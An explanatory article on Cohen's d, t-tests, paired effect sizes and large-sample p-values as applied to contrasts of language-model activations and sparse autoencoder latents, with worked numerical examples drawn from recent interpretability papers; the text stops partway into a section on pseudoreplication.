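# Effect sizes and significance tests for comparing neural network activations

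## What is being compared when researchers compare activations?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. To do this, it computes a very large number of intermediate values, called activations, and interpretability researchers try to work out what these values correspond to. They often start by running the model on two kinds of text, such as worked solutions to mathematics problems and ordinary web pages, and looking for activations that are higher on one kind than on the other. The pair of conditions is called a contrast. To summarise the result, researchers borrow statistics from fields such as psychology. They may use an effect size like Cohen's d, which expresses the difference between two averages relative to the spread within each condition, or a significance test, which produces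 a t-statistic and a p-value.

Such comparisons have three common uses. The first is to rank candidate features. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) did this to find features that might represent reasoning. The second is to locate task-related units. *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) compared responses to sentences with responses to strings of non-words to find the units most selective for language. The third is to measure separation along a steering direction, a vector added to a model's activations to change its output. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (Hundia, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) used this measurement to choose the layer at which to add the vector.

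### One number per token

In these statistics, a feature is any single number a researcher reads from the activations. Researchers can read one in several places.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. At each token position a transformer holds a vector, the residual stream, and each layer changes this vector by adding to it. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), the update amounts to:

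new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward part transforms the vector at a single position. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) explains that components in different layers are connected only through the residual stream, which makes it a natural place to measure. The simplest feature is one entry of the vector, which AlKhamissi and colleagues call a unit. In the Llama-3-8B model, the vector has 4,096 entries and there are 32 layers, so they had 131,072 units to examine.

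"Neuron" usually means something narrower. Inside the feed-forward part, a matrix of weights multiplies the residual stream, and a nonlinear function then acts on each resulting number separately. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) calls the outputs of that function neuron activations. A second matrix turns them back into a vector that the layer adds to the stream. But *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) notes that "neuron" can refer to a single dimension of any activation, so a reader has to check which numbers a study compared.

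Single neurons have a well-known drawback. Many of them respond to several unrelated kinds of input, a property that Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call polysemanticity. One proposed explanation is that networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions, by giving each concept its own direction in activation space and using only a few of these directions at a time. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to recover those directions. It is a small second network that researchers train to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few active components. Its first half computes a value for each component, or latent:

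latent value = max(0, w · x + b)

Here x is the activation vector, and w and b are weights and an offset learned in training. The autoencoder's second half multiplies each latent's value by that latent's direction and adds up the results to approximate x. Training penalises both the error in this approximation and the total size of the latent values, and the second penalty pushes most of them to zero. The largest autoencoder in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) had about 34 million latents, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. Many papers call latents "features", but Sharkey and colleagues point out that others prefer "latent" because "feature" already has too many meanings.

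The remaining option is to choose a direction first and measure how far each activation vector lies along it. For a contrast, the usual choice is the difference-in-means direction, the vector from the average activation in one condition to the average in the other. Hundia and colleagues compute the position of an activation vector a as

position = 2 (a − m) · v / |v|²

where v is the difference-in-means direction and m is the midpoint between the two averages. The scaling puts the average of one condition at +1 and the average of the other at −1. A projection of this kind takes positive and negative values and is almost never exactly zero. A latent's values over the same text are mostly zeros with a few positive numbers among them.

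All of these features yield one number per token, and the statistics that follow treat them alike.

### From two sets of texts to two distributions

The study by Ma and colleagues illustrates the whole procedure. For reasoning text they used, among other sources, a collection of 1,000 hard mathematics problems with detailed solutions, and for non-reasoning text they used part of the Pile, a large collection of general web text. They sampled 1,000 texts from each collection, cut each to 64 tokens, ran a model on them and recorded the value of every SAE latent at every token. For most of their models, the SAE had 16,384 latents.

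At this stage each latent has up to 64 values for each text, but the label "reasoning" or "non-reasoning" applies to the whole text. A worked solution contains many tokens, such as "the", that are unrelated to reasoning. Tokens from the same text also resemble one another, so 64 of them carry less information than 64 separate texts would. Ma and colleagues therefore kept only each latent's highest value in each text. This gave them two distributions per latent, one of 1,000 values from reasoning texts and one of 1,000 from web texts. They computed Cohen's d between the two distributions for every latent and kept the 100 latents with the largest d as candidates for further tests.

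Two such distributions may barely overlap or may overlap almost completely. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) plots them for a range of behaviours, using projections onto the difference-in-means direction. The two groups were well separated on the datasets where steering worked best and overlapped on those where it worked worst. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) also makes this comparison along other directions. Projecting onto any direction reduces each long vector to a single number, so researchers compare two sets of numbers.

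Researchers have no standard method for pooling, the step that reduces activations from many tokens to one number. They commonly take the activation at the last token, because attention allows the final position to draw on everything before it. AlKhamissi and colleagues did this for 240 sentences of twelve words and 240 strings of twelve non-words. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, used the last token of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, then took the absolute value of each activation, so a unit at −5 counts as responding more strongly than a unit at −2. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, also built their steering vectors from last-token activations.

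Another option is to average over tokens. *Topoformer* (2025), which examines how units with similar preferences cluster together in a modified transformer, takes the mean over each sentence before running a t-test. AlKhamissi and colleagues switched to the mean when they looked for units related to demanding reasoning and social inference instead of language. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, take the maximum, as Ma and colleagues do. To compare two collections of documents, they record only whether each latent is present in each document, then subtract the share of documents containing it in one collection from the share in the other.

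These choices can reverse a result. Suppose a latent has the following values on two texts of six tokens each (the numbers are invented).

| | Token values | Mean | Maximum | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 0, 0, 9, 0, 0, 0 | 1.5 | 9 | 0 |
| Text B | 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3 | 2.5 | 3 | 3 |

Text A scores three times as high as text B by the maximum, but lower by the mean. If one condition consisted of texts like A and the other of texts like B, a researcher who pooled by maximum would report a difference in the opposite direction from one who pooled by mean, even though both used the same activations and neither made an error. The maximum captures one strong response, which suits a concept that appears at a single word, while the mean captures a weak response that persists, which may suit something like tone.

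Text length also affects the comparison. If six more zeros followed text A, its mean would fall from 1.5 to 0.75, but its maximum would stay at 9. One reason Ma and colleagues give for preferring the maximum is that it is less sensitive to length and to repetitions of the same cue. Length still has some effect on the maximum, because a longer text has more chances to reach a high value. Using texts of the same length in both conditions removes the problem. Averaging also tends to narrow the spread between texts, which can inflate Cohen's d.

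Hundia and colleagues provide some evidence of how much the reading position matters. They built steering vectors for five behaviours in three models from free-text responses, and for each vector they picked the layer where the two conditions separated most. With activations averaged over the response, the chosen layer achieved a median of 89% of the improvement available at the best layer. The median was 80% with activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had generated anything, and 33% with activations from the last token of the response. The reading position affected both the steering vector and the measured separation, so these figures do not isolate the effect of pooling on the statistic. But they suggest that a separation score from one position is a poor predictor of the score from another.

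### Whether there is a difference, how large it is and what causes it

Given the two distributions, researchers can use a significance test to check whether they differ at all. The test starts from a null hypothesis, usually that the feature has the same average in both conditions across all the texts one might have sampled. Even when that is true, two samples of 1,000 texts will almost never have exactly equal averages, because chance determines which texts are in each sample. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one, if the null hypothesis and the test's other assumptions hold. A p-value of 0.01 means that, under those assumptions, a gap at least this large would occur in about one in a hundred such experiments. People often misread it as a 1% probability that the null hypothesis is true.

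Kryvosheieva and colleagues select the 1% of units with the largest t-statistics for grammatical against ungrammatical sentences. As a control with no real difference to find, they took only grammatical sentences, relabelled half of them "ungrammatical", and ran the selection separately on two halves of the data. The two selections shared 1.03% of their units, about what random selection would give. With the true labels, the overlap ranged from 63% to 95%, depending on the grammatical phenomenon.

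An effect size measures how large a difference is. The simplest is the gap between the two averages, but activations have no natural unit, so a gap of 1 may be large for one feature and trivial for another. Cohen's d therefore divides the gap by the typical spread among texts in the same condition. Suppose a feature averages 5 on reasoning texts and 4 on web texts. If texts of the same kind typically differ from their average by 0.5, d is 2 and the two groups overlap little. If they typically differ by 10, d is 0.1 and the feature's value would barely help anyone guess which kind of text produced it. With enough texts, both cases would give a very small p-value. Both would also give a large t-statistic, because it divides the gap by the uncertainty in the averages, which shrinks as the number of texts grows.

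Neither statistic directly identifies what causes the difference, because the calculation uses only the pooled values and the condition labels. Written-out reasoning differs from other text in vocabulary too, and Ma and colleagues mention recurring words such as "wait", "but" and "let". Their main contrast also differs in subject matter, since one collection is mathematics and the other is general web text. A latent that responds only to the word "wait" could have the same Cohen's d as a latent that tracks reasoning, if there is one. Ma and colleagues conclude that differences in activation are not enough to tell the two apart.

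When the inputs being compared are matched more closely, fewer explanations remain for a difference in their activations, and the difference is often smaller. *Topoformer* uses two kinds of contrast, one between naturally varied sentences matched only for length and word predictability, and the other between sentences that differ in a single word. It reports weaker selectivity for the single-word contrasts, as its authors had expected. Matching only helps show what makes a feature activate, not what the activation then does inside the model. Templeton and colleagues distinguish the claim that the concept is reliably present when the feature is active from the claim that intervening on the feature changes the model's behaviour in the relevant way.

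## How are Cohen's d and the t-statistic computed?

Cohen's d and the t-statistic divide the same difference between two averages by different quantities. Each statistic has several versions, and on the same activations one version can be five times as large as another.

### The formulas

Suppose a researcher has one value of a feature for each text, with n₁ texts in condition 1 and n₂ texts in condition 2. Let m₁ and m₂ be the averages for the two conditions, and s₁ and s₂ the standard deviations, which measure how far values typically lie from their average. To compute s₁, the researcher squares each value's distance from m₁, adds up the squares, divides the total by n₁ − 1 to get the variance, and takes the square root.

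Cohen's d needs a single measure of spread, but the two conditions usually have different ones. The usual solution is the pooled standard deviation:

sₚ = √( ((n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₂ − 1)s₂²) / (n₁ + n₂ − 2) )

This is the square root of a weighted average of the two variances, in which the condition with more texts counts for more. (It is unrelated to pooling over tokens.) Cohen's d is then

d = (m₁ − m₂) / sₚ

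Ma and colleagues rank SAE latents with this formula. They keep the sign of d, so a latent that is much more active on web text than on reasoning text has a large negative d and ranks at the bottom.

The discriminability index, d′, gives the two conditions equal weight whatever their sizes, and it ignores the sign:

d′ = |m₁ − m₂| / √( (s₁² + s₂²) / 2 )

When n₁ and n₂ are equal, the two denominators are the same, so d′ is the absolute value of d. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* uses d′ for activations projected onto the difference-in-means direction. If the projections are scaled so that the two means are +1 and −1, their difference is always 2, so d′ depends only on the standard deviations. It is 4 if both standard deviations are 0.5, and 1 if both are 2.

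The t-statistic divides the gap by its standard error. This is an estimate of how much the gap would vary if the researcher repeated the experiment many times with fresh texts. Student's t assumes that the feature has the same variance in both conditions, and therefore uses the pooled standard deviation:

Student's t = (m₁ − m₂) / ( sₚ √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

Welch's t does not make that assumption and keeps the two variances separate:

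Welch's t = (m₁ − m₂) / √( s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂ )

The p-value for a given t depends on the degrees of freedom, which are n₁ + n₂ − 2 for Student's test. For Welch's test, software estimates them from the variances and sample sizes.

### A worked example

Suppose a feature averages 1.8 on 200 reasoning texts and 1.2 on 200 web texts, with standard deviations of 1.0 and 1.4. (These numbers are invented.) The groups are equal in size, so the pooled variance is the plain average of 1.0² and 1.4², which is 1.48. The pooled standard deviation is its square root, about 1.22, and

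d = 0.6 / 1.22 ≈ 0.49

The two averages are about half a standard deviation apart. The standard error of the gap is 1.22 × √(1/200 + 1/200), or about 0.122, so

t = 0.6 / 0.122 ≈ 4.9

Here d′ is also 0.49 and Welch's t is also 4.9. The corresponding p-value is about one in a million.

Suppose the researcher has 400 reasoning texts and 100 web texts, with the same averages and standard deviations as before. The pooled standard deviation falls to 1.09 because the reasoning texts, which vary less, now make up most of the sample. As a result, d rises to 0.55 even though the feature behaves the same way, while d′ stays at 0.49.

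Student's t is still 4.9, but Welch's t is only 4.0. Most of the uncertainty comes from the web average, which is computed from fewer texts with a larger spread. In Welch's formula, the web texts contribute 1.4²/100 = 0.0196 to the squared standard error, and the reasoning texts contribute 1.0²/400 = 0.0025. Student's formula uses the pooled variance of 1.19 for both groups, which understates the uncertainty. The p-value is about one in a million with Student's test and one in ten thousand with Welch's.

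The error reverses direction if the larger group has the larger spread. The table compares the feature above with a second feature that has the same averages but with the two groups' standard deviations swapped.

| | SD on 400 reasoning texts | SD on 100 web texts | d | d′ | Student's t | Welch's t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 4.92 | 4.04 |
| Feature B | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 4.03 | 4.92 |

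Feature A ranks first by d, feature B ranks first by Welch's t, and the two are tied by d′. Unequal spreads are common with SAE latents, because a latent that is nearly always zero in one condition has almost no spread there.

### Corrections and other denominators

In small samples, d tends to overestimate the true effect size. Hedges' correction multiplies it by a factor slightly below 1, and statisticians usually call the result Hedges' g:

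g = d × (1 − 3 / (4(n₁ + n₂) − 9))

With 200 texts per condition, the factor is 0.998, so the correction hardly matters. *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* (Lakens, 2013) gives an example where it matters more, with ten ratings of each of two films. The mean ratings are 8.7 and 7.7, d is 1.13 and g is 1.08. Dividing by n instead of n − 1 in the standard deviations, as some definitions of d require, gives a d of 1.19.

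Glass's delta divides the gap by the standard deviation of one condition, usually the control. Lakens recommends it when the two standard deviations differ substantially, for example because an intervention changed both the spread and the average. In the worked example, Glass's delta is 0.43 with web text as the control and 0.60 with reasoning text as the control. If a latent barely activates on the control texts, the denominator is close to zero and the result can be very large.

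### How t and d are related

Student's t contains d. Its formula divides the gap by sₚ, which gives d, and then by √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂). Since 1/n₁ + 1/n₂ equals (n₁ + n₂)/(n₁n₂), it follows that

t = d × √( n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂) )

In the first example, the multiplier is √(40,000/400) = 10, so a d of 0.49 gives a t of 4.9. A reader who knows Student's t and both sample sizes can also recover d by dividing t by the multiplier. *Brain‐wide inferiority and equivalence tests in fMRI group analyses* does this to obtain effect sizes from the t-values of brain-imaging contrasts.

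When each condition has n texts, the multiplier simplifies to √(n/2), and Student's and Welch's t are identical. The pooled variance is then (s₁² + s₂²)/2, so Student's standard error is √((s₁² + s₂²)/2) × √(2/n) = √((s₁² + s₂²)/n), which is also Welch's standard error. The p-values can still differ slightly because the two tests use different degrees of freedom.

Within one study, every feature usually has the same n, so t is the same multiple of d for every feature, and ranking features by t gives the same order as ranking them by d. Kryvosheieva and colleagues describe their method in terms of a significance test. They select the top 1% of units by t, using Welch's version with 1,000 grammatical and 1,000 ungrammatical sentences for each phenomenon. They would have selected the same units with Cohen's d.

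The size of t still depends on n. With 1,000 sentences per condition, t is about 22.4 times d, and with 500 it is about 15.8 times d. A unit with a d of 0.5 would have a t of 11.2 in the first case and 7.9 in the second. The t-values from two studies are therefore comparable only if the sample sizes match.

When the groups differ in size, Student's t still ranks features in the same order as d, because the multiplier is the same for every feature. Welch's t may rank them differently, as features A and B show.

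### How precise is an estimate of d?

Another sample of texts would give a somewhat different d. The usual approximation for its standard error, which Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) use in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, is

SE = √( (n₁ + n₂)/(n₁n₂) + d² / (2(n₁ + n₂)) )

The first term reflects uncertainty in the two averages, and the second reflects uncertainty in the standard deviation used to compute d. A 95% confidence interval runs from d − 1.96 × SE to d + 1.96 × SE. If a researcher repeated the experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value of d.

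For the example with 200 texts per condition, SE is √(0.01 + 0.0003), or about 0.10, and the interval runs from 0.29 to 0.69. Plausible values for the true effect therefore differ by more than a factor of two. Halving the width of the interval would take about four times as many texts.

The interval is much wider when samples are small. For the film ratings, with ten ratings per film, Lakens uses a more exact method and reports an interval from 0.16 to 2.06 around the estimate of 1.13. The approximation gives almost the same interval, 0.19 to 2.07. The difference could therefore be anywhere from slight to very large.

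The formula assumes that the texts are independent and that the researcher did not pick the feature because its d was large. It also assumes that the two conditions contain different texts, which is often untrue in interpretability research.

### Paired comparisons

Many contrasts consist of matched pairs, such as a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical version of it, or the same prompt with two different answers. The two members of a pair share most of their words, so a feature that is high on one is usually high on the other. The correlation r measures how closely the two sets of values move together, and r = 1 means that the pairs, plotted as points, lie exactly on a rising straight line.

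Suppose a unit has the values 1.1, 3.0 and 5.1 on three grammatical sentences, and 1.0, 2.9 and 4.9 on their ungrammatical partners. The grammatical sentence has the higher value in every pair, by 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2. But the values range from about 1 to 5 across sentences, so the gap between the two averages is tiny compared with the spread, and Cohen's d is only 0.07. An alternative effect size divides the average of the paired differences, 0.13, by their standard deviation, 0.058, which gives 2.3.

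Statisticians write this second quantity as d_z, and it is also called the paired d:

paired d = average difference / standard deviation of the differences

Its relation to the ordinary d follows from the variance of a difference, which is s₁² + s₂² − 2r s₁s₂. If both conditions have the same standard deviation s, this becomes 2s²(1 − r), and the standard deviation of the differences is s√(2(1 − r)). Therefore

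paired d = d / √( 2(1 − r) )

The paired d is smaller than the ordinary d when r is below 0.5, equal to it at 0.5, and larger when r is above 0.5. At r = 0.9, it is 2.2 times as large. At r = 0.98, the denominator is √0.04 = 0.2, so the paired d is five times as large, and an ordinary d of 0.5 becomes a paired d of 2.5.

The simplified formula's assumption of equal variances matters when the correlation is high. With the worked example's standard deviations of 1.0 and 1.4, if r were 0.98, the paired d would be 1.29, but the simplified formula would give about 2.5. When the spreads differ, the differences between partners vary even if the values are almost perfectly correlated.

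A paired t-test uses the same differences. Its t-statistic is the paired d multiplied by √n, where n is the number of pairs, so dividing t by √n gives the paired d. A reader who mistakes the paired d for the ordinary d may greatly overestimate how far apart the two conditions are.

Caldwell and Vigotsky (2020), in *A case against default effect sizes in sport and exercise science*, describe the ordinary d as measuring the size of a change relative to the spread of the sample, and the paired d as a signal-to-noise ratio that measures how consistent the change is. They consider both legitimate and argue that the research question should determine which one to use. Lakens is more cautious about the paired d. Some statisticians regard it as an overestimate, because the correlation between paired measurements makes an effect easier to detect without making it bigger. Lakens finds it defensible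 in some situations but generally recommends versions that are comparable with unpaired studies. For the film ratings, the paired d would be 1.50 if the same ten people had rated both films, compared with 1.13 for two separate groups.

The choice between the ordinary and paired d depends on what the researcher wants to know about the activations. The ordinary d is the relevant measure of how well a monitor could tell the conditions apart by reading a feature on one new text, because that text has no matched partner to subtract. The paired d is more informative about whether changing one word reliably shifts the feature's activation. A paper has to state which one it reports, because "Cohen's d = 2.5" could describe two groups that barely overlap or two groups that overlap heavily but differ consistently within pairs.

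### Versions in recent papers

Recent interpretability papers often use unpaired statistics on paired data. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* runs each prompt with two opposite answers, then computes d′ without pairing the two sets of activations. Kryvosheieva and colleagues likewise apply Welch's t to minimal pairs as if they were separate groups. The choice of test affects which units they select. Suppose one unit has a d of 0.4 and a correlation of 0.5 between partners, and another has a d of 0.2 and a correlation of 0.98. Welch's t ranks the first unit higher, but a paired t-test would rank the second higher because its paired d is 1.0, compared with 0.4 for the first.

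Ma and colleagues use pooled d a second time, to test whether individual words can activate their candidate latents. They insert a few tokens into web texts and compare each latent's values with those on the original texts. They use an independent two-sample t-test, although the same texts appear in both conditions. They class a latent as "token-driven" if d is at least 0.8 and p is below 0.01. The d values from this test are comparable with those used to select the latents because both are computed with the same version of d. The 0.8 threshold would have a different meaning with paired d. A latent with a pooled d of 0.4 and a correlation of 0.9 between conditions would have a paired d of 0.89 and would meet the threshold.

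Aoki and colleagues combine the two approaches in a study of whether a language model can change its own activations to earn a higher score while repeating a fixed sentence. The score came from a probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations. In one condition the model earned a higher score when the probe's output was high, and in the other when it was low. For two of their three datasets, they used the same 256 sentences in both conditions. They tested the difference in the probe's output with a paired t-test, but reported a pooled d with the standard error for independent groups.

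Each choice is reasonable by itself, but together they can give results that seem to conflict. Suppose d is 0.1 and the correlation is 0.98 (again, invented numbers). The paired d is then 0.5, and with 256 pairs the paired t is 8, which is overwhelming evidence of a difference. The interval for independent groups runs from about −0.07 to 0.27, which includes zero. *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, a meta-analysis of how people judge news headlines, keeps the ordinary d but uses a standard error that allows for pairing:

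SE = √( 2(1 − r)/n + d²/(2n) )

Here n is the number of pairs. In the invented case, this gives an interval of 0.07 to 0.13, which excludes zero, in agreement with the test, and contains only small effects. Researchers use the names loosely. For example, the "Cohen's d" in the same meta-analysis divides by √((s₁² + s₂²)/2), the denominator of d′.

Other researchers set a fixed cut-off for d. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, Liang, Wang and Wang (2026) looked for "safety neurons", which respond differently to harmful and harmless requests, to edit the weights feeding into them. One of their criteria is a pooled d above 1.0, a threshold they set empirically. For the other, they take the difference between a neuron's average activation on harmful and on harmless requests, subtract the average difference across all neurons in the layer, and divide by the standard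 deviation of those differences. The result must be above 2.0.

Both criteria divide a difference by a standard deviation, but Cohen's d compares a neuron's gap with that neuron's own variation across requests, while the second score compares it with the gaps of other neurons. A neuron with a gap of 3 and a standard deviation of 10 has a d of only 0.3, but it easily passes the second criterion if most neurons in its layer have gaps near zero. Liang and colleagues included d because a few extreme values can produce a large gap. Their main text describes neurons that meet both criteria, but their appendix defines the final set as neurons that meet either one. Under that definition, the d criterion only adds neurons, so a neuron whose gap comes from a single extreme request can still enter the set.

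Some neurons will also have a d close to the cut-off, and a new sample would move some of them across it. With 200 requests per condition, an estimate of 1.0 has a 95% interval from about 0.8 to 1.2, and with 20 per condition the interval is about 0.3 to 1.7. But a cut-off on d marks the same effect size at any sample size, unlike a cut-off on t. With equal groups, a d of 1.0 corresponds to a t of about 7 for 100 requests per condition and about 22 for 1,000, so neurons with smaller and smaller effects would pass a fixed cut-off on t as the sample grew.

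## Why do p-values stop being informative in large samples?

When each condition has n texts, Student's t equals d × √(n/2), so any feature whose true d differs from zero will pass any threshold on t once n is large enough. Activations are easy to collect, so samples grow quickly. The 2,000 short texts in the study by Ma and colleagues, for example, contain up to 128,000 tokens. At that scale, a very small p-value may reflect a large difference between conditions, a trivial one, or an analysis that counts the same text many times.

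### How t and p change with the sample size

Suppose a feature has a d of 0.02. If its values are normally distributed in each condition, a random text from the condition with the higher average will have a higher value than a random text from the other condition about 50.6% of the time. The table gives t and p for this feature at each sample size, along with the smallest d that reaches p = 0.05.

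| Texts per condition | t for d = 0.02 | p for d = 0.02 | Smallest d with p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.89 | 0.28 |
| 1,000 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.088 |
| 10,000 | 1.4 | 0.16 | 0.028 |
| 100,000 | 4.5 | 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0088 |
| 1,000,000 | 14.1 | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁵ | 0.0028 |

A difference must be nearly a full standard deviation to reach significance with ten texts per condition, but only three thousandths of a standard deviation with a million.

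Once t is large, p falls roughly in proportion to e^(−t²/2), which equals e^(−nd²/4). Making p ten times smaller therefore takes about 23,000 more texts per condition when d is 0.02, but only about 37 more when d is 0.5.

Researchers who test many features often apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 16,384 SAE latents, the threshold falls from 0.05 to about 3 × 10⁻⁶, and the t needed to pass it rises from 1.96 to 4.67. With a million texts per condition, the smallest significant d rises only from 0.0028 to 0.0066. Bonferroni correction and the more lenient false discovery control both limit false alarms from testing many features. They don't remove features whose differences are real but negligible.

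Ranking features by p-value also fails when the p-values are too small for the software to represent. Standard double-precision numbers cannot represent positive values below about 5 × 10⁻³²⁴. In very large samples, p falls below that limit once t passes about 38, and software prints it as zero. With a million texts per condition, t reaches 38 at a d of about 0.054, so features with d values of 0.06 and 3 would both have a printed p-value of 0. Ranking them by t instead would give the same order as ranking them by d.

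### Why an exactly zero difference is implausible

A small p-value is evidence against the hypothesis that the two averages are exactly equal. In a drug trial, that hypothesis could be true, because the pill might do nothing and random assignment makes the two groups of patients alike except for chance. But two collections of text already differ in vocabulary, subject matter, punctuation and formatting, and a trained network computes each activation from many of these properties. For a neuron to have the same average on both collections, the effects of these differences would have to cancel exactly.

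Closely matched texts have fewer differences, but changing even one word alters the residual stream at that word's position and, through attention, at later positions. A researcher therefore learns little new by rejecting exact equality.

The null hypothesis of zero difference is sometimes exactly true, as it is for an SAE latent that never activates on either collection. A researcher can also make it true by splitting one collection at random, as Kryvosheieva and colleagues did when they relabelled half of their grammatical sentences.

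*Revisiting the Large n (Sample Size) Problem* (Spanos, 2023) traces the complaint about p-values in large samples to the statistician Joseph Berkson. He pointed out in 1938 that with some 200,000 observations, the p-value of a chi-square test would be small by any usual standard. He argued that a test is "no test at all" if researchers know the outcome in advance.

### What a p-value measures

The statistician Cosma Shalizi explains in *Any P-Value Distinguishable from Zero is Insufficiently Informative* (2015) that a p-value combines the size of a difference, the precision with which the data measure it, and the number of observations. A reader who sees only the p-value cannot separate them. For example, a d of 1 with 400 texts per condition and a d of 0.02 with a million texts per condition both give a t of 14.1.

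Even at a fixed sample size, ranking differences by p-value can give a different order from ranking them by size, because p-values also depend on how precisely each difference is estimated. *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models* (2026) compares activations for items involved in "clustering" and "switching" at successive layers of a Gemma model. The differences are significant at all the listed layers, with p-values from about 10⁻¹³ to 10⁻⁶⁹, while their estimated sizes vary fivefold. At layer 8, the difference is 0.26 and p is about 10⁻⁴¹. At layer 26, the difference is larger, at 0.46, but the evidence against zero is weaker, with p about 10⁻³⁴. Choosing between these layers by the smaller p-value would therefore select the one with the smaller difference.

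Shalizi suggests "statistically detectable" would have been a better term than "statistically significant". A small p-value means either that the data were sufficient to detect a difference or that the researcher was very unlucky. Shalizi recommends always reporting a confidence interval as well, because it distinguishes a parameter known to be tiny from one that the data hardly constrain.

Researchers in other fields have often overlooked that large samples can make trivial differences statistically significant. In *Too Big to Fail*, Lin, Lucas and Shmueli (2013) surveyed large-sample studies in information systems research, where samples often exceed 10,000 observations. They found that many papers supported their hypotheses using only a low p-value and the sign of a regression coefficient. They illustrated their recommendations with more than 300,000 camera sales on eBay. If 300,000 sales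 were divided evenly into two groups, any d above about 0.007 would be significant at the 0.05 level. A difference that small could easily be unimportant to a buyer or seller.

### Can severity rescue significance testing?

Spanos accepts that conventional thresholds mislead in large samples but would still use tests. Spanos considers a traditional remedy, lowering the threshold as n grows, to be ad hoc, and instead proposes following each test with a severity assessment, a calculation of which differences the result supports.

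Suppose a test has rejected the hypothesis that a mean is 2. The severity of the claim "the mean is at least μ₁" is the probability that the test would have produced a smaller t than it did if the mean were exactly μ₁. In one of Spanos's examples, 100 observations have an average of 2.726 and a standard deviation of 1.941, so t is 3.74. The claim that the mean is at least 2.562 has a severity of 0.80, but the claim that it is at least 2.726, the observed average, has a severity of only 0.50.

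The same calculation is useful for the feature with a d of 0.02 and a million texts per condition, where the standard error of d is about 0.0014. The claim that the true d is at least 0.019 has a severity of about 0.80, while the severity for at least 0.03 is practically zero. Read this way, the test result shows precisely how tiny the difference is.

In this simple case, the value with a severity of 0.80 is also the lower end of a one-sided 80% confidence interval, though Spanos does not regard the two as interchangeable. He also objects to replacing p-values with Cohen's d, because a single estimate ignores sampling uncertainty. That objection is fair when a paper reports d alone, but it matters less in practice when the paper adds a confidence interval, which leads to the same conclusion about this feature as the severity calculation.

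Spanos's main real-data example shows that using severity also requires choosing a threshold. An economics study with 24,730,930 observations reported a coefficient of 0.004 with a standard error of 0.002 (t = 2, p = 0.045). Spanos requires a severity of 0.977 and finds that the data support only the claim that the coefficient is at least 0.0000001. But when t is 2, the claim that the coefficient is at least zero has a severity of almost exactly 0.977, so the bound had to be near zero. At the 0.80 level used in the earlier example, the same data support a coefficient of at least 0.0023.

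Severity can therefore make a large-sample test interpretable by addressing how large a difference is, rather than only whether it exists. The researcher still has to decide what size matters, a decision that minimum-effect tests build into the null hypothesis. The severity calculation also depends on the test's assumptions holding, which Spanos treats as the most important condition. Spanos cites a case in which invalid assumptions raised the false-positive rate of a nominal 5% test to about 97%.

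### Small flaws in large samples

In a large sample, a slight flaw in how researchers collect or model the data can produce a significant result even when the true difference is zero. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2024) demonstrate this with simulations in *Minor Issues Escalated to Critical Levels in Large Samples*. In one, a device records counts that average 5 but registers every count of 1 as 0, which lowers the average by about 0.03. With ten observations, the standard error is about 0.7, so the bias hardly matters. With a million, the standard error falls to about 0.002, and the bias is fifteen times as large.

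Suppose one of two text collections has an extra space at the start of some documents, and this shifts a feature's mean activation by 0.01 standard deviations. With 1,000 texts per condition, t would be about 0.2. With a million, it would be about 7. The test would correctly detect a difference between the collections, but that difference would have nothing to do with the concept under study.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether an irrelevant variable predicts a count. Their model omitted another variable that did affect the counts, so it underestimated how much they varied. The irrelevant variable was significant more than 5% of the time even with ten observations. The false-positive rate rose until the sample reached about 100 observations and then levelled off.

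As the sample grows, a fixed bias makes the t-statistic keep growing, whereas an error in the assumed variance can leave the false-positive rate too high but stable. Some violations of the test's assumptions become less serious. For example, if the texts are independent, skewed activations distort a t-test less in larger samples, because averages of many values tend to follow a bell curve.

As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose a permutation test, which shuffles one variable many times, recomputes the statistic each time and compares the original result with the shuffled ones. This corrected the false-positive rates in their simulations. It would not remove the effect of the extra spaces, because shuffling the condition labels would break their link to the formatting as well as any link to other differences between the conditions. The shuffling must also follow the structure of the data,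 so if whole documents belong to a condition, the researcher should shuffle the labels of documents, not those of individual tokens.

### How many independent observations are there?

In all the formulas so far, n is the number of independent observations. Tokens from one document share a topic, an author and a style, and each token's activation also depends on the tokens before it. Treating them as independent is pseudoreplication, a term from biology for counting repeated measurements of the same thing as separate evidence.

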